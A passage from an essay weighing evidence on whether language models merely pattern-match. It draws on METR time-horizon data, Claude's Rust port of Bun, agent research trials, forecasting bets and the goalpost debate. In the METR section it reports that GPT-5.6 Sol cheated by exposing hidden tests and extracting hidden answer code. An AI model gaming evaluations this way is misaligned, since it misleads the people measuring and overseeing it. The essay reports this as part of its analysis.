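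METR's results also suggest that slips don't simply accumulate with length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of these tasks, all six attempts would end the same way on only about 3% of them. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences between tasks of similar length. LeCun could say that e varies from task to task, but then length alone would predict much less.

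*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. If the error rate per minute of human work were constant, a model that solved 90% of two-minute tasks would solve only 21% of 30-minute ones. This doesn't refute the formula, because human minutes are a poor proxy for tokens, but it does mean that multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian calculates that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

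### Where the measurements run out

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if its test includes tasks that the model can't do. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

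GPT-5.6 Sol added the problem of cheating. METR (2026) defines this as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

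| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Finding an exploit takes skill, but it doesn't show that Sol could have written the software.

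METR published newer results on 20 November in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the 2025 paper, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. METR's new set has much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

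Critics doubt that performance on the older tasks reveals much about performance on ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task and that few tasks penalize mistakes. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, and that their topics are public, so a developer could train towards them, even by accident. One of the method's main creators, writing for METR (2026), accepts that developers can use any automatically scored task for training, so scores on such tasks are likely to overstate performance on real work, but he still stands by the long-run trend.

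Performance also varies greatly by field. According to the METR post, horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

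Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Bun kept having. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude, up to 64 at a time, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner.

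The copies of Claude produced about 690 million tokens of output. If any error had ruined the work for good, Claude would have needed to make fewer than about one error per billion tokens to have an even chance of success. It made errors far more often than that. The first draft took about two days and did not compile. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. In the first full run of the tests, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did.

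Claude could repair so much because Bun already had an excellent set of tests. They are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could check the Rust version too. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. At least two separate copies of Claude also looked for bugs in each change, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

Sumner supervised the work closely. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. When copies of Claude began undoing each other's work, he restricted the commands they could use. When he noticed long comments justifying dubious workarounds, he told the reviewing copies to reject them. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

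The Rust version works well enough for daily use. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

Claude can't have memorised the Rust version, because it did not exist yet. But the Zig code specified nearly everything the program should do, so Claude had to translate a design rather than invent one. Someone who thinks models recombine patterns could reasonably expect them to be good at that.

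The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" runs the instruction inside it in every version of the program, while Rust's "debug_assert!" leaves that instruction out of the version users get. Claude translated one as the other, so a step that updated a list of files disappeared. A program that copies the form of code without working out what it does could be expected to make this mistake, but a human translator could easily make it too. The tests had already caught most other errors, so the ones that got through are weak evidence of what kinds of mistake Claude usually made.

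### Research questions without a test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that no program can grade. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar data.

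Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and more for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Researchers from the original teams graded the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas resembled the researchers' own, but the agents gave them up after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours. When all of them failed, it argued that models of this kind contain no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

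AI reviewers checked the agents' drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Finding a mistake isn't always enough for an agent to recover from it, because a rejected paper may need a new idea, whereas a compiler error points to a faulty line.

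The study has only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The original teams had spent months on their questions, and no human researchers tried to answer them in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would not have helped, since neither agent had used half of its $3,000. Some members of Kirgis's team were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which they say could have influenced their choices. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had similar problems.

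Even research with easily checked results can be hard for agents, because checks help them discard bad ideas but they still have to come up with good ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test in which six models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model. Training time is easy to measure, but people had already reduced it 82 times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shortened it by about 1% and 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%.

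### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who used the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more changes to code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people did not use new apps any more than before.

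Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. This would happen even if the models reasoned perfectly, so the figures are weak evidence for the pattern-matching thesis. They would be stronger evidence if the extra code were bad, but the researchers could judge its quality only indirectly, from how much people used the apps.

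### Which system the claim covers

Claims about language models do not all cover agents:

| Claim | Pure language model | Reasoning model | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020: form alone can't teach meaning | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| LeCun: errors compound with length | Covered | Covered, but the model may correct itself | Covered, but tools help it to recover |
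| Bender and Inie, 2026: flawless performance doesn't make a system intelligent | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A programming agent has the compiler and program output that Bender and Koller's Java example excluded, and its developers have usually also trained it on feedback from tests. The 2020 claim is about a different system, so the Bun port does not refute it, and the claim is not a reason to expect an agent to fail.

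A closer test of the 2020 claim would put a pure language model in the same harness, with examples of how to use the tools. If it finished long tasks nearly as well as the fully trained model, text prediction would account for most of the skill. A defender of the claim could still say that the compiler supplied the link to the world, so the tester would also need to compare the two models without the compiler.

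### Telling the readings apart

The performance reading predicts that agents will fail on long tasks unlike those in their training. The mechanism reading makes no prediction about task length until someone specifies the mechanism. For example, if a model relies on many narrow rules for common programming languages, it should do badly in a language it has never seen, even with a good manual. The definitional reading makes no predictions about tasks of any length.

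The Bun port had a familiar language, public source code and thorough tests, so it can't separate these accounts. A better test would use private programs written after the model's training ended, and ask agents to add features that take engineers about a day. Agents would work under three conditions:

- They write in a common language and can run the code and its tests.
- They write in an invented language, with a manual, a compiler and tests.
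- They write in a common language but can't run anything, and the tester grades the result with hidden tests.

Engineers would do the same tasks, because an invented language would slow them down too.

| What the agent does | Invented language, with tests | Common language, nothing can run |
|---|---|---|
| Recombines familiar code | Nearly always fails | Does well on common kinds of program |
| Applies general methods, with slips that tests catch | Falls about as far as engineers | Gets much worse as tasks get longer |
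| Lacks understanding by definition | No prediction | No prediction |

A critic could predict that agents will finish fewer than a fifth as many tasks in the invented language as in the common one, while engineers will finish at least half as many. If agents also finished at least half as many, the critic would withdraw the claim that they depend on familiar code. Repeating the first condition with well-known public programs would show how much recall helps.

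The failures in research need a different test. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer, so models' weak judgment may reflect a lack of practice rather than a limit on what they can learn. If so, the gap should narrow in a field soon after developers find a reliable way to score its work. If developers trained models on expert grades of research plans for two years and the models still abandoned good ideas after one weak experiment, this explanation would be much less likely.

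## Bets and dated predictions

Few people on either side have attached a number and a date to a claim about language models. Many of the best-known examples of models' mistakes are records of what one model did on one day, not forecasts, so a later model can get every example right without contradicting the person who collected them.

### Mistakes collected after the fact

In January 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus published a list of sentences that GPT-2 had finished badly. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Marcus took such failures as a sign that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches". That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar failures by GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which somebody with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice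 into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same sentences to a later version of GPT-3. By his count, it corrected five to seven of GPT-2's nine failures, depending on how strictly they are judged, and four and a half of the earlier GPT-3's six. In its completions, the person who drank the juice survived, and a host took the legs off a table that was too wide for the doorway instead of sawing the door in half.

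This comparison favors the newer model. Marcus and Davis had said that their sentences were not a representative sample, and that they had dropped the ones that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled sensibly. Models pick their words partly by chance, so a second try at a list of failures will usually look like progress. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. If a tester asks it 20 questions, and a week later repeats the ten it got wrong, the unchanged model will get about five of them right. Alexander also tried a similar question beside each original, to check that OpenAI had not trained the model on Marcus's examples. To measure improvement, he would have needed to ask both versions new questions.

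Marking the answers takes judgment too. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus counted as a mistake. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a good guess at how the text continues. When Alexander made clear that he wanted the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English".

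Alexander agrees that correcting the examples does not refute the general claim they illustrated. ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, would say hello again if a user typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, and ELIZA would still not be intelligent. Marcus's general claim is that language models have no robust model of how events unfold. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he writes that he argued this about GPT-2 in 2019 against Yann LeCun, who thought the mistakes showed only that nobody had trained the model to do maths. Marcus stands by the claim "100% even today". But he did not say which mistakes GPT-4 would make, so GPT-4's answers could not prove him wrong. Bender and Koller took more of a risk with "Three plus five equals", because they applied it to every pure language model.

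### Five pictures and three years

Alexander had a bet at stake when he re-ran those sentences. In June 2022, he wrote that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that draws pictures from descriptions, kept mixing up which object had which property. He expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research". A reader named Vitor replied that the program had no internal world model, and that solving the problem was probably as hard as building a general artificial intelligence.

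They bet $100 on whether an image model could draw five scenes, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and a woman with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

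The scenes test compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. DALL-E 2 drew the right parts but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Marcus was not a party to the bet, but in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (September 2022) he explained that when he says AI has hit a wall, he means compositionality above all.

That month, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet by getting three of the five scenes right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to judge the output of AI systems, had his team check, and they judged only one scene correct. Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that his team tested these newer programs in January 2024 and both still fell short, with DALL·E 3 getting two scenes right. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander,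 2025) reports that GPT-4o drew all five correctly at the first attempt on 1 June 2025, and that Gwern ruled for Alexander.

Vitor's forecast failed, but Alexander's other forecasts did badly too. Alexander had predicted that a model would get three scenes right within a few months, but by his own marking none did until December 2024, two and a half years later. He had also guessed that DALL·E 3 would "solve all of these problems". Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023, and none did.

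The bet's terms favored Alexander. A model that drew a given scene correctly one time in ten would have a 65% chance of drawing it correctly at least once in ten tries, and a 77% chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt, which is much better evidence, since such a model would do that only once in 100,000 tests.

Marcus accepted the result but not the conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he says he stayed out of the bet because he thought it was "stupid". The bet's descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had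 both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

These mistakes lean towards ordinary people and ordinary bicycles, much as GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own" when decoding a cipher. But Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That scene was not among Alexander's five, so training on the famous descriptions can't explain all the improvement. GPT-4o could apparently combine a few parts in a new way, but failed when there were more parts or the parts were very unusual.

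Some of Marcus's evidence is now out of date. He mentioned poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% a year later. One of his examples from 2022 was a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison shared a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A single picture, whether a failure or a success that somebody chose to post, is weak evidence of how often the program succeeds.

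Marcus predicts that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to catch models in mistakes like these, because of limits built into the technology. "Easy" needs a definition, and his own search suggests one, since he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. If a model fails on one description in five, a tester needs about 30 descriptions to find six failures, which is possible in an hour. If it fails on one in a hundred, the tester needs about 600. By this definition, the forecast would be wrong if an independent tester could not find six failures in an hour.

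### Prime numbers and the Super Bowl

People without special training can also make claims that could be proven wrong. In March 2025, an essayist who writes as twilightpatriot argued that AI imitates only a small part of the human mind, and supported this with two tests. His February 2026 follow-up, *Can Machines Think Redux*, returns to those tests and describes what had changed.

For one test, he asked models to list the Super Bowls in which the winning team's score was a prime number. In 2025 every model he tried got the list wrong. One commented "not a prime, but still fun to list" on a wrong entry. In the other test, he asked image generators for a scene with a third-quarter moon, the half-lit moon that follows a full one. They usually drew a full moon and sometimes a crescent.

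The Super Bowl test is better designed than it looks. The essayist checked that the same models could list every Super Bowl score and every prime number up to 1,000, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure. Wu and colleagues included a similar check when they asked models to count in base nine. The essayist also gave a reason for the failure that applies to other questions. He argued that a system limited to matching patterns can't think about football scores and prime numbers at once, because texts hardly ever discuss them together.

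By February 2026, the models he tried passed the Super Bowl test most of the time, by writing a short program to sort the scores. He does not count this as thinking, because a person with the list in front of her doesn't need a program. That is a fair point about how people do it, but his explanation still fails. To write the program, a model has to work out that it must check whether each winning score is prime, which means combining the two subjects he said it could not combine.

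A stricter test would forbid the use of programs. Even then, requiring a perfect list would be harsh, because a solver who misjudges one score in a hundred would get all of the roughly 60 Super Bowls right only 55% of the time. A better test would count the wrong entries and include other unlikely pairs of subjects, such as English kings who died in leap years. If models did well on the Super Bowl and badly on the kings, the essayist could reasonably suspect that developers had trained them on his question.

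Image generators still usually failed the moon test in February 2026, though they sometimes passed. The essayist had predicted this kind of error from what artists tend to draw, and frequency effects in text make his explanation plausible. He attributes the small improvement to larger training sets and more computing power, and says it came "without affecting the core ontological differences" between people and machines.

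No moon or football list could be evidence for or against those differences. He had already written in 2025 that he would not be surprised if AI eventually beat some of his tests, so he did not change his position when it beat one. But this means that AI's success could discredit his tests but not his thesis. He now offers two new tests and says that AI fails them in ways no human ever would. He could check that by giving them to people, though he expects most to refuse one and thinks most could do the other, if sometimes poorly.

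### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most detailed bet on the future of AI is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. They announced it on 30 December 2024. Under the terms set out by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters
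- do the same for new novels
- write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write a Pulitzer-calibre book with little or no human help
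- write an Oscar-calibre screenplay with little or no human help
- make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery with little or no human help
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Seven of the ten tasks don't require a prize-winning book, screenplay or discovery, so Brundage needs at least one of those three to win. He can't use a separate system for each task. A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task.

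If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those stakes, a bettor in Brundage's position would need to be about 91% sure of winning to break even. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to be completed, each would need about an 89% chance to reach that. But both men have promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

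In November 2026, the bet has 13 months to run, and some tasks look much closer than they did:

- *Video games.* GPT-6 Astra matched people on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although with a special harness and on a 64 by 64 grid. The bet covers almost any new game.
- *Code.* Claude's translation of Bun ran to half a million lines, but it started from a finished program and introduced 19 known regressions. The bet asks for bug-free code from a plain description.
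- *Proofs.* Claude and OpenAI's models have both produced long computer-checked proofs. For the bet, a system must translate 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. One that succeeds 97% of the time would manage that only about 54% of the time.
- *Discovery.* The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably the best candidate, but Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months, which is hard to call little or no human involvement.

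The judges will have most trouble with the books and screenplays, because "Pulitzer-calibre" is a matter of taste. Marcus also made an interim forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Anyone scoring it has to decide how reliable an answer about a novel must be, which the bet leaves to its judges.

The bet measures performance, so neither result would settle how a model works internally. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they did not say what seven would mean.

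### Dates that enthusiasts missed

Some enthusiasts have made equally specific predictions that turned out wrong. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, quotes Elon Musk's 2024 guess that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him to a bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts that had come due, grades Musk's as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

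The same review marks two other forecasts as false. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, a definition that others could check. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems in 2025.

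One miss doesn't prove that a 60% forecast was unreasonable, because such forecasts should fail four times in ten. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. McLau scores 0.36, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. Less than a year after McLau's deadline, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the prize problems. McLau was still wrong about the date and the model, and Claude did not work alone. But it would have been a worse mistake to take his miss as evidence that language models could never contribute to such a proof.

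Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, hedged more. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The research papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Kirgis and colleagues in 2026 suggest that it could not yet do that work. If no model can by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner could still say that it had been plausible. A probability would have let readers score his prediction.

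The table gives the position in November 2026. A dash means that the forecaster's response is not known.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis | August 2020 | GPT-3's understanding of the world "is often seriously off" | Describes GPT-3 only; a later version corrected about 4.5 of 6 examples | Marcus still says that models lack robust world models |
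| Vitor | June 2022 | No image model will draw three of five scenes by June 2025 | Failed; GPT-4o drew all five | – |
| Alexander | June 2022 | Such mistakes will disappear within months | Failed; it took about two and a half years | Withdrew his early claim of victory and waited |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2022–2023 | 90% chance that a model wins the image bet in 2023 | Did not happen | – |
| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Mostly false | – |
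| Taelin | Before 2025 | HOC will have AGI by the end of 2025 | False | – |
| McLau | Before 2025 | 60% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by an o-series model in 2025 | Did not happen | – |
| twilightpatriot | March 2025 | Models can't combine Super Bowl scores with prime numbers | Failed by February 2026, when models used code | Says that using code isn't thinking; offers new tests |
| twilightpatriot | March 2025 | Image generators can't draw a third-quarter moon | Mostly still true in February 2026 | Credits larger training sets for the occasional success |
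| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | "Strikingly plausible" that models do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open, but too hedged to fail | – |
| Marcus against Brundage | December 2024 | AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | – |
| Marcus | 2025 | Failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Open | – |

### Which forecasts get a score

In his 2025 post, Alexander writes that whenever people have named something AI can never do without real understanding, AI has gone on to do it by better pattern-matching. This kind of record is bound to look bad for the critics, because a prediction of "never" can be proved wrong but can't be confirmed while time remains. If critics named 50 things that no language model will ever do, and models have since done 20 of them, the record would include only those 20 failed predictions, even though the other 30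 may all be correct.

Undated claims give enthusiasts the opposite advantage. "AI will one day do this" can come true but can't be proved false, so enthusiasts would win every time on a list of settled claims without dates. Vitor could lose his bet only because he had agreed to a deadline, and Musk could be wrong for the same reason.

The list excludes vague claims. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat". Scoring this would require a common-sense test that both cats and computers can take. Two years later he gave better examples, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. He said AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as any 17-year-old can, or learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as any 10-year-old can. Either claim would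 make a good forecast if it had a date. The bet between Marcus and Brundage won't test them, because Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a body.

LeCun gives these examples because he thinks most human knowledge comes from the senses. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as a body of text that would take 170,000 years to read. This may explain why a model trained on text would be bad at loading a dishwasher, but it doesn't predict which written questions the model will get wrong.

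People also remember striking mistakes better than ordinary successes. Most readers who have heard about the fatal grape juice have never seen a list of the questions that GPT-3 answered sensibly, and Marcus and Davis kept no record of the questions they dropped. Striking forecasts are easier to remember too. Musk's is famous, while hardly anyone remembers the people who expected nothing dramatic by the end of 2025.

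Who agrees to bet also matters. Vitor's loss is often treated as a failure of critics in general, although Marcus had declined to join in. Marcus has challenged Musk, who is an easier opponent than most AI researchers. He and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa had already offered Musk a $500,000 bet in 2022, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Being right about Musk's date deserves little credit if most experts also thought it was too early.

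Forecasters initially gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the 2027 bet, so his victory would surprise few people and add little support to his view of language models. Brundage's prediction, at 17%, is riskier in Popper's sense, so a win would add more support to his view.

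## The charge of moving goalposts

Marcus and Brundage wrote down their ten tasks in advance, so neither can change the list now that machines have made progress on it. Most critics of AI never wrote such a list, and enthusiasts accuse them of making up the requirements as they go. In the usual version of the charge, a critic says only a thinking machine could do some task. A machine then does it, and the critic replies that the task never required thinking and names a harder one. If critics always do this, no result could count against the pattern-matching thesis, and their confidence in it is not evidence about machines.

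### From chess to chatbots

The complaint is much older than language models. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems. People now call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a similar remark, usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

Elaine Rich used the same idea in a serious definition of AI. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) quotes her description of the field as an attempt to get computers to do "things at which, at the moment, people are better". By that definition, a task stops belonging to AI once machines do it better than people. This is a sensible way to define a research field, because researchers move on from solved problems, but as a definition of intelligence it would mean that no machine could ever be intelligent.

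Chess is the standard example. People once regarded chess programs as demonstrations of machine intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force and understood nothing. They had a reason, since Deep Blue could do little except play chess. Its victory showed that a machine can play superb chess without a human champion's general abilities, which nobody could have been sure of beforehand. Someone who had said only a thinking machine could beat Kasparov should have admitted the mistake, but did not have to call Deep Blue a thinker.

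### Four tests for a revision

People may change their minds for good reasons or bad ones. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- *Did the same person hold both positions?* Suppose that three of ten critics say chess requires thought, three say conversation does, and four say mathematical proof does. As machines master each skill, the critics who named it concede and stop writing about it. The public argument moves from chess to conversation to proof, although none of the ten has moved a goalpost.
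- *Did the person offer the earlier criterion as sufficient, or only as a sign?* A doctor who treats fever as a sign of flu can still say that a particular patient with a fever doesn't have flu.
- *Did anyone show that the test was flawed?* The reason has to be one that would also have applied if the machine had failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified meets this standard, because the faulty tests rejected correct work as well as giving away memorised answers.
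- *Does the new claim forbid anything?* This is Lakatos's requirement that a revision predict something new.

### Three critics

Bender is the clearest example of a definitional critic. In 2020 she and Koller defined meaning as something that could not be learned from any amount of text, and in 2026 she and Inie wrote that even flawless performance would not make a system intelligent. The two positions are consistent, and she never said that any score would be enough, so the charge of moving goalposts fails against her definition.

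She has widened the scope of her claim, though. The 2020 argument left out systems trained on anything besides strings, while her recent statements cover commercial chatbots. The wider claim doesn't rule out any result that the narrower one allowed, so it doesn't predict any better.

Marcus is a performance critic, and his record is mixed. He presented GPT-2's mistakes in 2020 as signs of a general weakness, so he did not have to give up his view when a later model stopped making them. He was right that Alexander's image bet had a flaw, but that flaw does not explain all of the improvement. His forecast that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 could be proved wrong once somebody defines "easy".

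Anyone who counts failures as evidence must also count successes. Imagine a sceptic who is 80% sure that a model can't reason. She thinks a model that can't reason has a 30% chance of passing some test, and one that can has a 90% chance. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should rise to about 97% if the model fails and fall to about 57% if it passes. She can reasonably remain a sceptic after a pass, but if a pass would leave her confidence at 80%, a failure should not raise it.

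Chollet, who designed the ARC test, has the strongest defence because he was already working on later versions when o3 did well on the first. Designers also risk being wrong about the new versions, as ARC Prize was when Astra's results contradicted its forecast for ARC-AGI-3. But the tasks Chollet counts as "easy" have become harder for people too, which weakens his defence.

### A student who has seen the solutions

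Critics who say language models don't reason are often asked why the models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. In December 2025, Floridi and colleagues answered by comparing a model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem to one of them if the format is the same. For example, GPT-4 did well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test. They suggested that its training text may have contained descriptions of such puzzles, or that OpenAI may have trained it to solve them.

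They mainly discuss abduction, which means inferring a cause that would explain an observation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. They argue that models only imitate abduction. The table gives their explanation for each of several possible observations.

| Observation | Floridi and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|
| A model beats people on a reasoning test | It met many similar examples in training |
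| A model fails when somebody rephrases the problem | It had learned only the template |
| Newer models give more coherent explanations | They approximate human language better |
| A future model gains an "abduction engine" | Needing one shows that the model alone did not reason |
| A model keeps its score when the format changes | None; they expect that it may fail here |

Each explanation is reasonable, but together the first four account for success, failure, improvement and redesign. Only the last row could count against them, and even there the prediction is only that the model "may fail", which one success would not contradict.

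The evidence supported them in 2024, when the remark about small kiwis, a slight change to a familiar kind of problem, lowered even o1-preview's accuracy. To make the claim possible to refute, they could predict how much more such a change will lower a new model's score than the scores of a group of students. If the two drops were about equal, they would have to withdraw the comparison with the student or accept that it fits the students as well.

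Floridi and colleagues say they are discussing models as of 2025 and are agnostic about future systems. So they have not moved the goalposts, but nobody can use their paper to dismiss what a model did in 2026.

### What the critics reply

Critics often answer that enthusiasts treat their separate claims as one. Bender's claim is about meaning, Marcus's about robust models of events, and LeCun's about learning from the senses. A chatbot that passes an exam refutes none of these. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Most leading models no longer fit that description, because companies now train them on pictures and tasks as well as text.

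The reply is true, but the critics' shared slogan weakens it. In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, the journalist Jesse Singal calls "stochastic parrot" a floating signifier, a phrase that different speakers use to mean different things. He quotes Manheim's description of a "conflationary alliance", in which groups gain support from a phrase while disagreeing about what would change their minds. A critic who accepts that support and then disowns his allies' claims benefits from the slogan without taking responsibility for what they use it to say.

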